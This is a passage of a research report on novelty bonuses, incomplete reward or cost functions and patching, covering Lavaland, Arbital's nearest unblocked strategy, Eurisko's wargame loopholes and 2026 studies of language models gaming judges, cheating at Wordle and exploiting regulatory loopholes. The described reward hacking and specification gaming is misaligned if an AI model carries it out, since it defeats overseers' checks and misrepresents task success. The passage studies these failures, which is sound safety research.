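Much of the later work still measures coverage. *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing* (Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues, 2025) introduced cMarlTest, which puts two agents into *Lab Recruits*, a maze game of buttons and doors. One agent acts, while the other only observes and shares its observations. An observation gets a higher reward the less it resembles its closest match in memory.

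Ferdous and colleagues measured how many button and door states the agents reached, how many connections between buttons and doors they tried, and how much floor they covered. On medium-sized levels, cMarlTest reached over 70% of the button and door states, while a single agent stayed below 60%. On large levels, even the best coverage was around 55%. The single agent had a similar novelty reward, so the experiment tests the value of adding a second agent rather than the value of curiosity. They left bug detection to future work.

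Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, saved checkpoints across a map and restarted agents from promising ones. Their agents covered more of the map than curiosity-driven reinforcement learning did, and parallel agents on one machine fully explored a world measuring 1.5 by 1.5 kilometres within 10 hours.

Novelty alone can also lead a tester away from the places developers care about. *Inspector* (2022) describes a curiosity-driven agent that found two likely bugs, including a corner where the player could stand in midair. In *Preference-conditioned Pixel-based AI Agent For Game Testing* (2023), the same agent covered only 16% of the pathways the testers wanted checked, while an agent rewarded for both novelty and a preferred style of exploring covered 80%. Bugs in a build may also stop curiosity-driven agents from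 learning properly, according to *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025).

In the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) separate two parts of testing, encountering a behaviour and recognising that it is wrong, and note that they need not be learned together. They also describe EA's use of reinforcement learning in *Battlefield 2042* and *Dead Space*, where learned policies handled difficult navigation and scripted bots did the rest. Their account of these deployments mentions no novelty bonus.

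### A missing wall and a missing cost

A missing wall is an omission in the rules of a game world, where the physics engine permits a move the designers meant to forbid. When a cost is omitted, the designers may have intended to allow the move. A game can have either fault without the other. The agents in these game studies had no cost function, so the experiments can't show whether seeking novelty leads agents to missing costs.

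A missing wall resembles a missing cost because designers specify walls and costs one by one, and an agent responds to what they specified rather than what they meant. But a hole in a wall often leads to ground that no intended route crosses, so the map's layout tends to place novel areas behind the fault. The layout doesn't link novelty to unstated harm in this way.

Missing walls are also easier to detect than forgotten harms. Gordillo and colleagues could draw a boundary because they knew where players should not be, even if they did not know how players would get there. When designers have forgotten a harm, they have no such boundary to check, so an agent can cause the harm undetected. A studio can also discard the test run and repair the wall, whereas a robot in a real building may find a forgotten hazard by causing the damage.

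Fire in the game *Lab Recruits* is a closer example of an omitted cost than the missing walls are. Levels can contain fires, and a player who repeatedly walks through them dies. The novelty reward that Ferdous and colleagues describe includes no penalty for fire, and their definition of a state lists only doors and buttons. They report coverage and time, but not how often the player burned.

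## A robot whose reward says nothing about lava

Unlike the *Lab Recruits* study, an experiment in *Inverse Reward Design* counted a harm that the reward left out. A designer writes a reward for a world of dirt and grass, and the robot then encounters lava. The robot had no novelty bonus, so the experiment shows what an incomplete reward does by itself and whether caution reduces the damage. The effect of adding a bonus has to be calculated separately.

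### One map without lava and one with it

Lavaland is a grid world with four kinds of terrain: dirt, grass, target and lava. The robot should reach the target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid the lava. The designer writes the reward for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map is 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. Lavaland has no separate cost function, so harms appear as negative rewards. The missing cost is the lava penalty that the designer never wrote.

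The experiment had four conditions, which differed in what the robot could sense:

| Condition | What the robot senses | Why the written reward fails on lava |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | One signal per terrain, including lava | The lava signal is always off on the training map, so its weight makes no difference there |
| Reward hacking | Two sensors that agree about dirt, grass and target | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
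| Raw observations | A list of numbers for each cell, with no lava signal | The designer fits a linear function to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, and its value for lava is arbitrary |
| Classifier features | The output of a program that sorts cells into dirt, grass and target | The program has no category for lava |

In the last two conditions, the designer wanted the target to be worth 1, dirt 0.1 and grass −0.2, but forgot that lava might exist. The blind spot is an omission in the first condition and an extrapolation error in the last two. In all four conditions, the researchers measured harm as the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

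### The written reward as evidence

An ordinary robot maximises the written reward wherever it goes. A robot using inverse reward design instead assumes that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour *on the training map*, and infers which true rewards would explain that choice.

Each reward is a list of weights $w$, one per feature of the terrain. The reward for a path is $w\cdot\phi$, where $\phi$ adds up the features along the path. Let $\tilde w$ be the written weights, $w^*$ the true ones, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals of the paths that $\tilde w$ produces on the training map. The method models the designer's choice as

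$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto e^{\,\eta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi}.$$

The number $\eta$ expresses how reliable the designer is. At zero, the designer writes rewards at random. As $\eta$ grows, the designer becomes more certain to write one whose paths are truly good. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for the true weights,

$$P(w^*=w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\,\eta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

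where $P(w)$ is its probability before the designer wrote anything, and $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing $Z$ exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so the researchers used approximations. One sums over a random sample of rewards. The other sums over paths, which amounts to treating the written reward as $\eta$ demonstrations of good driving on the training map.

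Suppose the written reward leads the robot across eight dirt cells to the target. One candidate reward assigns 1 to the target, 0.1 to dirt, −0.2 to grass and −10 to lava. Another is identical except that it assigns +10 to lava. The path is worth $1 + 8\times 0.1 = 1.8$ under both, and both have the same $Z$ because no path on the training map crosses lava. The written reward therefore gives no evidence for one candidate over the other, and if the weights were independent to begin with, the probabilities for lava's weight do not change. A candidate that assigns a high value to grass becomes less likely, because a designer who liked grass would be unlikely to have written a reward that avoids it.

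The calculation shows that the written reward contains no information about lava, and it gives the robot no evidence that lava is harmful. Whether that result keeps the robot safe depends on the planner.

### Planning for the worst case

If large positive and large negative weights for lava are equally likely, their average is zero. A robot that maximised expected reward would then cross lava as if it were neutral ground. The researchers avoided this by drawing a sample of weight lists from the posterior and planning for the least favourable:

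$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_{s\in\xi}\;\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(s).$$

Here $\xi$ is a path, and $w_i$ is one of the sampled lists. The minimum applies separately to each step. The researchers also tried choosing one worst list for the whole path, but the stepwise version was much more robust, and they suspected that the limited sample was the reason. The whole-path planner needs a single sampled list that rates every dangerous terrain badly, while the stepwise planner can use a different list for each terrain.

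Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because zero reward is arbitrary. If one option scores zero under every sampled list, the robot takes it unless the other option is better under every list. Shifting the scale can therefore change the choice. In a preliminary comparison, the best reference point was the average behaviour on the training map. The researchers thought this was because the two maps were similar, so the robot could usually follow a familiar kind of path. They also tried the starting cell, which makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.

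### How often the robots entered lava

In both conditions with terrain signals, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. With raw observations, the method worked about as well, even though the designer had forgotten lava and the robot had no signal for it. The paper plots how often robots entered lava but doesn't state the numbers, so the size of the reductions is hard to judge.

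Classifier features were much harder for every method. For the literal robot, there was a good chance that the classifier would label at least one lava cell as the target. The cautious robot had to work from the classifier's outputs, which made both the true reward and the uncertainty about it harder to infer.

The robots that followed the written reward literally entered lava because the path through it scored well under that reward. They already had the grid's layout when they planned, so they had nothing to explore and no visit counts from which to calculate a novelty bonus. Lavaland therefore provides direct evidence that an incomplete reward causes harm and that caution about unfamiliar terrain reduces that harm, but it provides no evidence about curiosity.

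### Four routes with a novelty bonus

In an invented example that adds the bonus, a robot chooses one of four routes on each trip by the score $r + \beta/\sqrt n - c$. Here $r$ is the reward, $n$ is the number of earlier visits to the route, and $c$ is the stated cost, which has a weight of 1. Route A is familiar and safe. Route B is a hazard that the designer listed, route C is equally harmful but unlisted, and route D is unlisted and harmless.

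| Route | Task reward | Visits | Stated cost | True cost | Score at $\beta=0$ | Score at $\beta=1$ | Score at $\beta=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.8 | 25 | 1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.80 |
| D | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.30 | 1.80 |

Without a bonus the robot always takes A and does no harm, even though the cost function omits C. C scores higher than A once $\beta$ is above 0.44, where $0.8 + \beta/2$ exceeds $1 + \beta/20$. The written reward was enough to lead the robot into the hazard in Lavaland, but here the robot takes C only because of the bonus.

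The stated cost works as intended on route B, raising the $\beta$ at which B overtakes A from 1.33 to 8. If a worried designer multiplied the penalty weight by ten, B's threshold would rise to 68, but C's would stay at 0.44.

At $\beta=1$ the robot takes C and D 12 times each before A is as good. Each then has 16 visits and a bonus of 0.25, which brings its score down to A's 1.05. At $\beta=2$ the robot takes them 41 times each. In both cases it still returns to them occasionally, because A's own bonus keeps shrinking as the robot uses it. It stops returning to C for good only when C's bonus has fallen to 0.2, the difference in task reward between A and C. This takes 25 visits in all at $\beta=1$ and 100 at $\beta=2$, so doubling the bonus weight quadruples the final count.

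A trip along C has a true value of −0.2, compared with 1.0 for A, so the first 12 trips at $\beta=1$ lose 14.4 units of true value. The 12 trips along D lose only 2.4. The bonus is the same for both routes, and if there were many routes like D for each one like C, the covariance between the bonus and the missing cost would be weak.

The fading bonus limits how often the robot repeats a mistake, but it fades only through visits. Suppose each trip along C has a 5% chance of destroying the robot, and the four earlier trips happened to end well. The chance of losing the robot is 46% over 12 trips and 88% over 41. If the ground has since weakened so much that the next trip is sure to be fatal, a robot with any $\beta$ above 0.44 is destroyed within two trips, before further visits can reduce the bonus on C.

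### Charging for unfamiliarity

Suppose the designer turns the bonus into a penalty of $\kappa/\sqrt n$. With $\kappa=1$, A scores 0.95, C and D score 0.30, and B scores −0.40. The robot stays on A, which protects it from a hazard nobody listed but also means it gives up D.

With these rewards, the robot loses nothing by avoiding D, because A has a higher reward. But suppose D were worth 1.4. After the charge it would score 0.90, still below A, and the robot would forgo 0.4 on every trip. Only visits to D can reduce the charge, and the robot doesn't make any, so it would keep repeating the mistake. A novelty bonus, by contrast, shrinks with repeated visits. The worst-case planner in Lavaland has the same drawback as the charge, and *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that the planner would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

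A large penalty can even make the robot prefer a known harm. If A is closed and $\kappa$ is 4, B scores −1.0 and D scores −1.2, so the robot chooses B, the listed hazard, over D, the harmless route. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, warns of a similar extreme, in which a robot heavily penalised for uncertainty takes a harmful action because it is certain of the reward.

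A designer might instead keep the bonus and add a pessimistic cost. If the robot assumes that C and D each have a cost of 1, C overtakes A at a $\beta$ of 2.67 rather than 0.44. This is a large improvement, but a strong enough bonus still outweighs the assumed cost as long as both are terms in one sum. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* uses pessimistic estimates of unknown costs to extend a guarantee of safe exploration.

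### Asking the designer

The robot has the same information about C and D, so neither a bonus nor a penalty can make it treat them differently. The designer might be able to tell them apart, and several follow-ups to Lavaland let the robot ask the designer.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with a program that buys flights. Its designer would pay \$5 to avoid a stopover and \$3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the program picks the best flight on offer, a \$7 non-stop one, and never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Inverse reward design can't recover that preference, because it learns only which flight was best from the final reward. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions, one that would make the program buy a \$6 overnight flight and one that would make it buy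 an \$8 daytime flight. Neither flight is the best available, but choosing the second reward function reveals that she dislikes flying overnight.

Comparisons between inferior options can reveal a great deal. If there are ten possible reward functions, asking for the best one has ten possible answers. Comparing them in pairs can reveal their complete order, out of 3,628,800 possibilities. To choose each question, the program maximises

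$$H[\text{answer}] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[H[\text{answer}\mid \text{true reward}]\bigr],$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The first term favours questions whose answers the program cannot yet predict. The second removes questions that the designer herself would answer almost at random.

Mindermann and colleagues tested this on flight shopping and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. When each question offered only a few reward functions, even randomly chosen ones, the program needed as few as five questions to do better in new environments than full inverse reward design. When the program chose its questions actively, it did better still and often recovered the true reward completely.

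These questions don't solve the problem of lava, however. The training environment included overnight flights, even though they never affected the final choice. But the training map had no lava, so no two paths there differ in how much lava they cross. Mindermann and colleagues say that the method can't infer a weight for a feature missing from training, and they give Lavaland as the example.

Liampas moved the questions to the environments the robot meets after deployment. The robot collects a batch of these, and the designer answers the same question separately for each one. In one experiment, each new batch added features that earlier ones lacked, and the robot reached optimal performance after about 40 answers, compared with 10 to 30 when all the features were present from the start. The earlier method, using a single environment, came close to the best performance after about 50 questions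 but never fully identified the true reward.

The robot has to act in a batch of environments before anyone answers questions about them, so it uses a cautious planner in the meantime. While the robot was very uncertain, the variance of its expected reward was about half that of a planner without caution. But its routes earned much less, and in some pictured examples it stayed near the start. Liampas calls this "blindness to success". The experiment measured lost reward and variance, so it doesn't show how many harmful cells the robot entered while it was learning.

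Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, have the robot ask about particular states. Their method starts from the designer's picture of the world, which may be wrong. If no optimal plan in that picture visits a state, the designer may have wanted the robot to avoid it, and if every optimal plan visits a state, it may be a goal. The robot then looks for a plan in the real world that reaches every possible goal and avoids every possibly forbidden state. It asks "do I need to avoid s?" about a state in the way, or a similar question about a goal, only if there is no such plan. On the four routes, such a robot could keep using A without asking anything. If A closed, it could ask about C and D to find out which was safe.

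Across five kinds of grid, the average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.25, with the highest average on a grid of 121 cells. The method guarantees that the robot never acts against the designer's expectations, but only if the robot has an accurate model of the designer's beliefs, which Mechergui and Sreedharan assumed. They also compared their method with a modified form of inverse reward design, whose plans violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average. But the modified form skipped the calculation of probabilities over true rewards, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the original method would have performed.

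Their more fundamental objection is that there may be no true reward to infer. Suppose one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, and the designer has confused them. Any reward that looks right to her makes the robot press the wrong switch. But this holds only if the reward is for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would work even though she has confused the switches. The objection therefore applies to rewards that depend on a mistaken belief about *how* to reach a goal, and the designer of Lavaland made a different mistake.

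None of these follow-ups questioned real people. Liampas and Mindermann and colleagues simulated the answers from the true reward, while Mechergui and Sreedharan looked them up in the known sets of forbidden states and goals. A real designer who forgot about lava would probably recognise the danger as soon as the robot asked. But a designer who didn't know that a material was toxic might confidently give the wrong answer when asked about it.

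### Hazards that the sensors cannot separate

In the raw-observation condition, the robot had no lava signal but avoided lava because it produced different sensor readings from dirt. If the readings had been identical, $w\cdot\phi$ would have been the same for lava and dirt under any weights. Lava and dirt would then have had the same worst case, and the robot would have crossed both. Asking the designer questions would not have helped either, unless the questions showed her something that the robot's sensors missed.

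A novelty bonus computed from the same readings would not draw the robot to lava, because lava would count as familiar dirt. However, a bonus that counts *positions*, like the one Electronic Arts used to test its game maps, would still send the robot to unvisited cells, including lava cells. It would increase the robot's exposure to lava in exactly the case where inverse reward design could not protect it.

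The method can also fail when the sensors do detect a difference. *Inverse Reward Design* considers only linear rewards and warns that a linear reward would probably not fit if the robot saw terrain as amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose the colour of lava lay exactly halfway between the colours of dirt and the target. Any linear reward that assigned 0.1 to dirt and 1 to the target would have to assign 0.55 to lava. The robot would then be confident that lava was worth crossing, so worst-case planning would not make it avoid lava.

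### The missing experiment

To test the claim directly, researchers could take a benchmark with several kinds of hazard and remove one kind from the agent's cost signal. They could then vary the weight of a novelty bonus and record how often the agent causes the removed hazard. No such experiment appears to have been published, but the literature on safe reinforcement learning is so large that one could easily have been missed.

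Researchers could use *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, to test how a novelty-seeking agent behaves when a cost is omitted. The benchmark has separate costs for hitting obstacles or entering hazard regions, exceeding a speed limit, rising above a set height, touching the ground with a restricted limb and leaving a permitted area. The result may well depend on which of these the researchers omit. A bonus for new positions should encourage an agent to leave its permitted area, since it is likely to reach positions outside it that it has never visited. Speeding along a familiar path would earn no such bonus.

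A useful test would need four groups of agents, covering every combination of bonus or no bonus and hazard listed in the cost function or omitted from it. The robots in Lavaland entered lava with no bonus at all, so without the no-bonus groups, researchers could mistake the effect of an incomplete cost function for the effect of curiosity. The groups with a complete cost function would show whether the bonus increases contact with the hazard even when the agent is penalized for it. If the bonus added more violations when the hazard was omitted than when it was listed, that would be a sign that the bonus worsens the effect of the omission. Researchers would have to count violations throughout training, not only in the finished agent.

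## Adding a penalty after each violation

A designer who can't foresee every hazard can still add a patch, which is a penalty or prohibition introduced after a particular bad behaviour has appeared. For example, the designer might add a penalty for lava after someone notices the robot entering it. The main argument against relying on patches is that the agent may switch to a similar behaviour that the patch doesn't cover.

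### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, a page on a wiki about mathematics and AI alignment, presents the argument as a series of rounds. In round $i$, a system has preferences $U_i$, and the best plan it can carry out is $X_i$. The designers find $X_i$ unacceptable, so they add a penalty $P_i$ that covers it, changing the preferences to $U_{i+1} = U_i - P_i$. The system then settles on a plan that looks fine. When it later becomes more capable or gains new options, its best plan becomes $X_{i+1}$, which differs from $X_i$ just enough to avoid $P_i$. The designers add another penalty, and the cycle repeats.

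In the page's example, designers ask an AI to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. When it becomes clever enough to consider giving people heroin, the designers add a penalty of 100 for that. It turns to cocaine, so they penalise every drug on the official schedule. It then starts research on a drug that isn't on the schedule. After further patches, it builds a separate machine to give out the heroin, pays humans to do it, and plans an advertising campaign for voluntary use.

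The substitute resembles the original plan because similar plans usually score well for the same reasons. Suppose heroin scores 100 for happiness, cocaine 98 and taking out the garbage 5. A penalty of 100 on heroin lowers its score to 0 but leaves cocaine at 98, so the agent chooses cocaine. The designers wanted it to take out the garbage, but that still scores 93 points less than cocaine.

### Three preconditions

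Arbital gives three conditions under which designers should expect this pattern. The system's search must be able to find another plan that meets the same criterion when one plan is blocked. The domain must be too rich for anyone to describe all the relevant plans close to the blocked one. And the system must lack a complete specification of what the designers value.

A novelty-seeking agent easily meets the condition about search. It seeks unfamiliar states, and most states in a large environment are unfamiliar, so blocking one leaves many others. But seeking novelty doesn't favour states similar to the blocked one. A simple visit count gives the same bonus to unvisited rooms next door and across the building. With RND, the next target may tend to look different from the last, because time spent near one hazard also lowers the bonus for similar hazards.

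Arbital explains richness with tic-tac-toe. If designers forbid a program to play in the centre, they can check every other square and confirm that none serves the same purpose. Whether such a check is possible depends on the environment, but a novelty bonus increases the number of states they have to check. The plans that matter most under a task reward alone are those close to the best one, whereas a bonus may make any reachable state the most attractive at some point, even if it is useless for the task.

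The condition about values depends on the task reward and the cost function, since a novelty bonus contains no information about what people want. In Arbital's example, nobody needs to patch a chess program's choice of moves because winning is exactly defined. Arbital expects no such definition for most other purposes. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers has a very complicated shape, and a few labelled examples are unlikely to determine it. In this report's terms, the condition holds wherever the missing cost is positive.

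A commenter on the page, called Paul there, objects that nobody sensible will build a system to maximise something and then rule out bad solutions one by one, because this "looks totally doomed". He takes the argument as a reason to avoid systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal. A novelty-seeking agent is such a system, so his objection doesn't defend it against the argument. Developers also do rule out bad solutions one by one in practice, as several experiments from 2026 show.

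### White vases and blue vases

A common illustration is a cleaning robot that rushes and knocks over a white vase. Its designers add a rule against breaking white vases. On the next run it breaks a blue one, so they add a rule for blue vases, then red, then mauve. The robot breaks all of them because it rushes to save time. The rules don't make rushing any less rewarding, so the robot continues to rush around vases of any colour the rules don't cover.

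An engineer can write a rule broader than the accident that prompted it. If a robot breaks a white vase while sweeping, the engineer can penalize breaking any vase. The engineer could also address the cause by teaching the robot to sweep in a way that keeps it away from the shelves. These fixes work well when the engineer knows which category the accident belongs to. They help less when the next accident has a different cause, which may often happen with a novelty bonus. For example, the robot might next investigate the fuse box, which a rule about vases doesn't cover.

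Another reply is to let the robot generalise. It could infer what the rules for white, blue and red vases have in common instead of obeying each one separately. Even a single patch requires some generalisation, because the robot must recognise a white vase in any position and any light.

This could work quickly. Suppose the robot initially considers two explanations equally likely: either people object to breaking vases of every colour, or they object to each colour independently with a probability of one half. Each objection to a new colour doubles the odds of the first explanation against the second. After the white vase, the odds are 2 to 1, and the robot should assign a probability of $\tfrac23 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12 = 83\%$ to people objecting to blue. After objections to three colours, the probability for the next colour is 94%. A cautious robot would stop breaking vases after one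 or two patches.

However, the robot can only generalise to categories it already considers. It can't learn from these patches to avoid breaking mirrors unless it also has a hypothesis about fragile objects. Generalisation by neural networks helps only when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits, as with "don't break vases", which is simpler than a list of colours. If people deliver the reward by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of the reward may be the button press itself, which would give the robot a reason to get the button pressed by any means.

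A novelty-seeking robot might provide better examples to learn from. If it broke things because they were unfamiliar, it would move on to a mirror and then an aquarium once vases were familiar. Adding a penalty after each of these violations would suggest a rule about fragile objects rather than just vases. Nobody appears to have tested this, and the designers would have to pay for the damage.

### Eurisko and the changed rules

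The vase robot is imaginary, but the organisers of a wargame did patch their rules against a program in the early 1980s. Lenat's *Nature of Heuristics III* describes how he entered his program Eurisko in a national wargaming tournament where each player spent a trillion credits on a futuristic fleet. The rules ran to more than a hundred pages. Eurisko spent 1,300 hours of computing time designing fleets, simulating battles between them and turning the differences between winners and losers into new design rules.

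Eurisko won the 1981 tournament with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous weapon. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and the enemy with 15. Eurisko's fleet also included a tiny ship that no normal weapon could hit. If the battle went badly, that ship could hold the front alone while the rest withdrew for repairs before resuming the fight.

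The organisers then changed the rules to exclude the designs Eurisko had found. For example, they prohibited repairs, which made the unhittable ship nearly worthless. Eurisko searched under the new rules, found different loopholes and won again in 1982.

Every fleet had to keep its fuel tenders away from the fighting. Eurisko used warships as tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. One of the organisers' rule changes made this swap slower. According to Lenat, the changes introduced more loopholes than they eliminated. One new loophole let a damaged ship fire on itself and sink so that it would not reduce the whole fleet's agility.

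The case supports the claim that a search will find another loophole when designers close one. It gives weaker support to the claim that the new loophole will be the nearest one. The main ships of the 1981 fleet were slow and heavily armoured, while most of the 1982 ships were very fast and had no armour. A patch written to cover close copies of the 1981 fleet would therefore have missed the 1982 fleet.

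Eurisko had no novelty bonus, since it judged fleets by whether they won. But one of its rules of thumb was to examine extreme cases, which led it to designs that human players ignored. Lenat thought it benefited from a large space of designs that people had hardly explored. He also took part in the search, removing rules he considered bad every morning and rewarding those he liked, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. His comparison of loopholes opened with loopholes closed is his own judgement, and he gives no count.

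### How a novelty bonus changes the sequence

In both the vase case and Eurisko's tournaments, the objective stayed the same when the rules changed. The robot rushed to save time and Eurisko tried to win battles, so any substitute strategy had to serve the same goal as the one it replaced. If a substitute serves that goal well, the agent keeps using it until somebody intervenes.

Language models show how persistent this can be. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had three models play ten games in a row of *Wordle*, in which the player guesses a hidden word. The models remembered earlier games and could find the solution by cheating. A model often took several games to discover how to cheat, but after doing it once, it almost always did it again.

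A fading novelty bonus produces a different pattern. The next target attracts the agent because it is unfamiliar, and it needn't resemble the last one. Its attraction fades with use. An extension of the four-route example shows this. In that example, a robot at $\beta=1$ takes an unlisted hazardous route 12 times before its familiar route is as good. Suppose there are $m$ such hazards, each with a task reward of 0.8 and four earlier visits, and no unfamiliar harmless routes.

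Without patches, the robot causes $12m$ harms before it first returns to the familiar route. If the designers instead patch each hazard after its first violation by adding a penalty of 1, the robot causes $m$ harms and the designers add $m$ patches. The patched route's score falls to $0.8 + 1/\sqrt5 - 1 = 0.25$, below the familiar route's 1.05, so the robot doesn't return to it.

For comparison, suppose there is no bonus and each hazard has a fixed task reward between 1.1 and 1.2, which is more than the familiar route's 1.0. With ten hazards and 1,000 trips, the results are as follows:

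| | No patches | Patch after each first violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | 1,000 harms on one route | 10 harms on ten routes |
| Novelty bonus, $\beta=1$ | 160 harms on ten routes | 10 harms on ten routes |

The figure of 160 is higher than 120 because it includes the robot's occasional later returns to the hazards. The total never exceeds 210, however long the robot continues.

With a fixed reward, the robot moves to the next hazard only after someone patches the current one. Without patches, it would harm one thing repeatedly and never discover the other nine. With the novelty bonus, it visits all ten whether or not anyone writes a patch. A hazard's score falls from 1.30 to 1.25 after one trip, so the robot tries each of the other hazards before it repeats any. The first ten trips therefore cause ten different harms with or without patches. Patches make a difference only from the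 eleventh trip onwards, which is too late if a single visit is enough to cause a disaster.

Patches also depend on somebody noticing. If inspectors spot each violation with a probability of only 10%, the expected number of harms before the robot first returns to its familiar route is

$$\frac{1-0.9^{12}}{0.1} \approx 7.2$$

per hazard, or 72 for all ten. By the time a slow inspector reports a hazard, the robot may have lost interest in it, and the designers may wrongly credit the patch with having stopped the behaviour.

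Even a late penalty has some value, because it stays in the cost function when the robot is replaced, while the old robot's familiarity with the hazards is lost. The replacement starts with no visits, so it gets the full novelty bonus everywhere. Without the penalties it would repeat its predecessor's violations, but with them it would be discouraged from the start. If one broader rule covered all ten hazards after the first violation, there would be one harm instead of ten. But a rule broad enough to cover every unlisted route would also close the harmless ones.

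### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (October 2026) tested whether a fix removes a known exploit. The experiment used a grid of 25 cells with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The robot can vacuum up dirt and carry it to the bin one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt earns the same reward as vacuuming it. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

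Osei trained one agent for 500 episodes on the sensor's signal. After training, it covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. She then trained a second agent for 800 episodes with a penalty of 1 for each covering and another 1 for ending the episode with undelivered dirt. The penalty had a weight of 2, so the agent gained 1 from the sensor and lost 2 for each patch it covered.

| | Sensor reward only | With the constraint |
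|---|---|---|
| Final sensor score | 23 | 23 |
| Dirt delivered, out of 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |

The cost in this world measures the gap exactly. By the end of an episode, every unit of dirt that has left the sensor's view is under a rug, in the bin or still in the robot's hands. Covered and undelivered dirt each count once towards the cost and delivered dirt counts once towards the true reward, so

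$$\text{rise in sensor score} = \text{true reward} + \text{cost}.$$

If a designer stopped every episode before the cost exceeded a cap $K$, the true reward could therefore never fall more than $K$ short of the rise in the sensor score. Osei proves this but does not train an agent with such a cap.

Her conclusion that the constrained agent neither hid nor abandoned dirt conflicts with her figures. She reports a total cost of 1 for its final run, with no covering. Under her definition, the only other source of cost is undelivered dirt, so the agent must have ended the episode carrying some. Her sensor scores are also inconsistent. She describes a single fixed layout and a final score of 23 for both agents, but reports that the score rose by 2 for one and by 3 for the other.

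The penalty may not fully explain the deliveries. Half of each training batch for the constrained agent came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, which the unconstrained agent didn't receive. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the constrained agent's true performance fell back towards the unconstrained agent's. The penalty removed the incentive to hide dirt, but the agent seems to have needed the demonstrations to learn what to do instead.

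The most important limit for the argument about patches is that Osei penalised both known exploits at once, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would have switched to one left unpenalised. It also had no novelty bonus. She could test substitution by penalising only the covering. The agent could then still gain one point per episode by picking up dirt and keeping it, but no more, because it can't pick up a second unit until it delivers the first. This world is closer to tic-tac-toe than to a real house, because a designer can list both ways to cheat.

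### Language models after a loophole closes

Several studies from 2026 followed language models in settings with many more ways to cheat. The clearest evidence of substitution comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They trained a small model on mathematics problems, with a second language model as the judge of its answers. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds and gave each a score called its exposure,

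$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per training step (256), $\hat p$ is how often the model gives this kind of answer before training, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A kind of answer that the model gives 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time receives about 3.1 rewards per step. One that the model gives only 0.3% of the time receives about 0.7, even though the judge accepts it 85% of the time. In all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited the judge, the first kind of answer to take over was the one with the highest exposure.

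They then repeated four runs with a rule that blocked one kind of answer. In two runs, the rule blocked a kind that had not taken over originally, and the outcome didn't change. In the other two, it blocked the kind that had taken over, and a different worthless answer took over instead. The rule delayed the takeover by only 10 steps in one of these runs and 20 in the other, out of 300 steps per run.

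The substitute in these runs depended on what the model already tended to write and what the judge accepted. In one of the two cases it was the answer with the next-highest exposure, and in the other it ranked third. No kind of answer with an exposure below 1.92 took over in the main runs. Some had a low exposure because the judge hardly ever accepted them, and others because the model seldom gave them. A novelty bonus would not change what the judge accepts, but it would make rare answers more frequent, and the acceptable ones among them might then take over. This danger is an inference, since none of the runs had a bonus. Lyu and colleagues also had to plant the worthless answers in the model's earlier training, because it almost never produced them naturally.

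Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) continued patching for much longer in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated regulatory systems, 32 of them based on real rules from before the authorities closed known loopholes. A model in training proposed plans, and a second model simulated and scored the results. In an airline ticket environment, for example, the first model proposed booking a cheaper flight with a stopover at the real destination and skipping the last leg. After each round, every successful exploit became a written patch, and any later plan that violated a patch received no reward.

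In the environments based on real rules, the model found 61% of the loopholes that the authorities had since closed. Liu and colleagues extended the training in five of these environments from 10 rounds to 100, and the model kept finding new loopholes until the end, although its best scores came early. Many patches described a plan's wording rather than its mechanism, and later plans often kept the mechanism but changed the wording. This is very close to the pattern that Arbital predicts.

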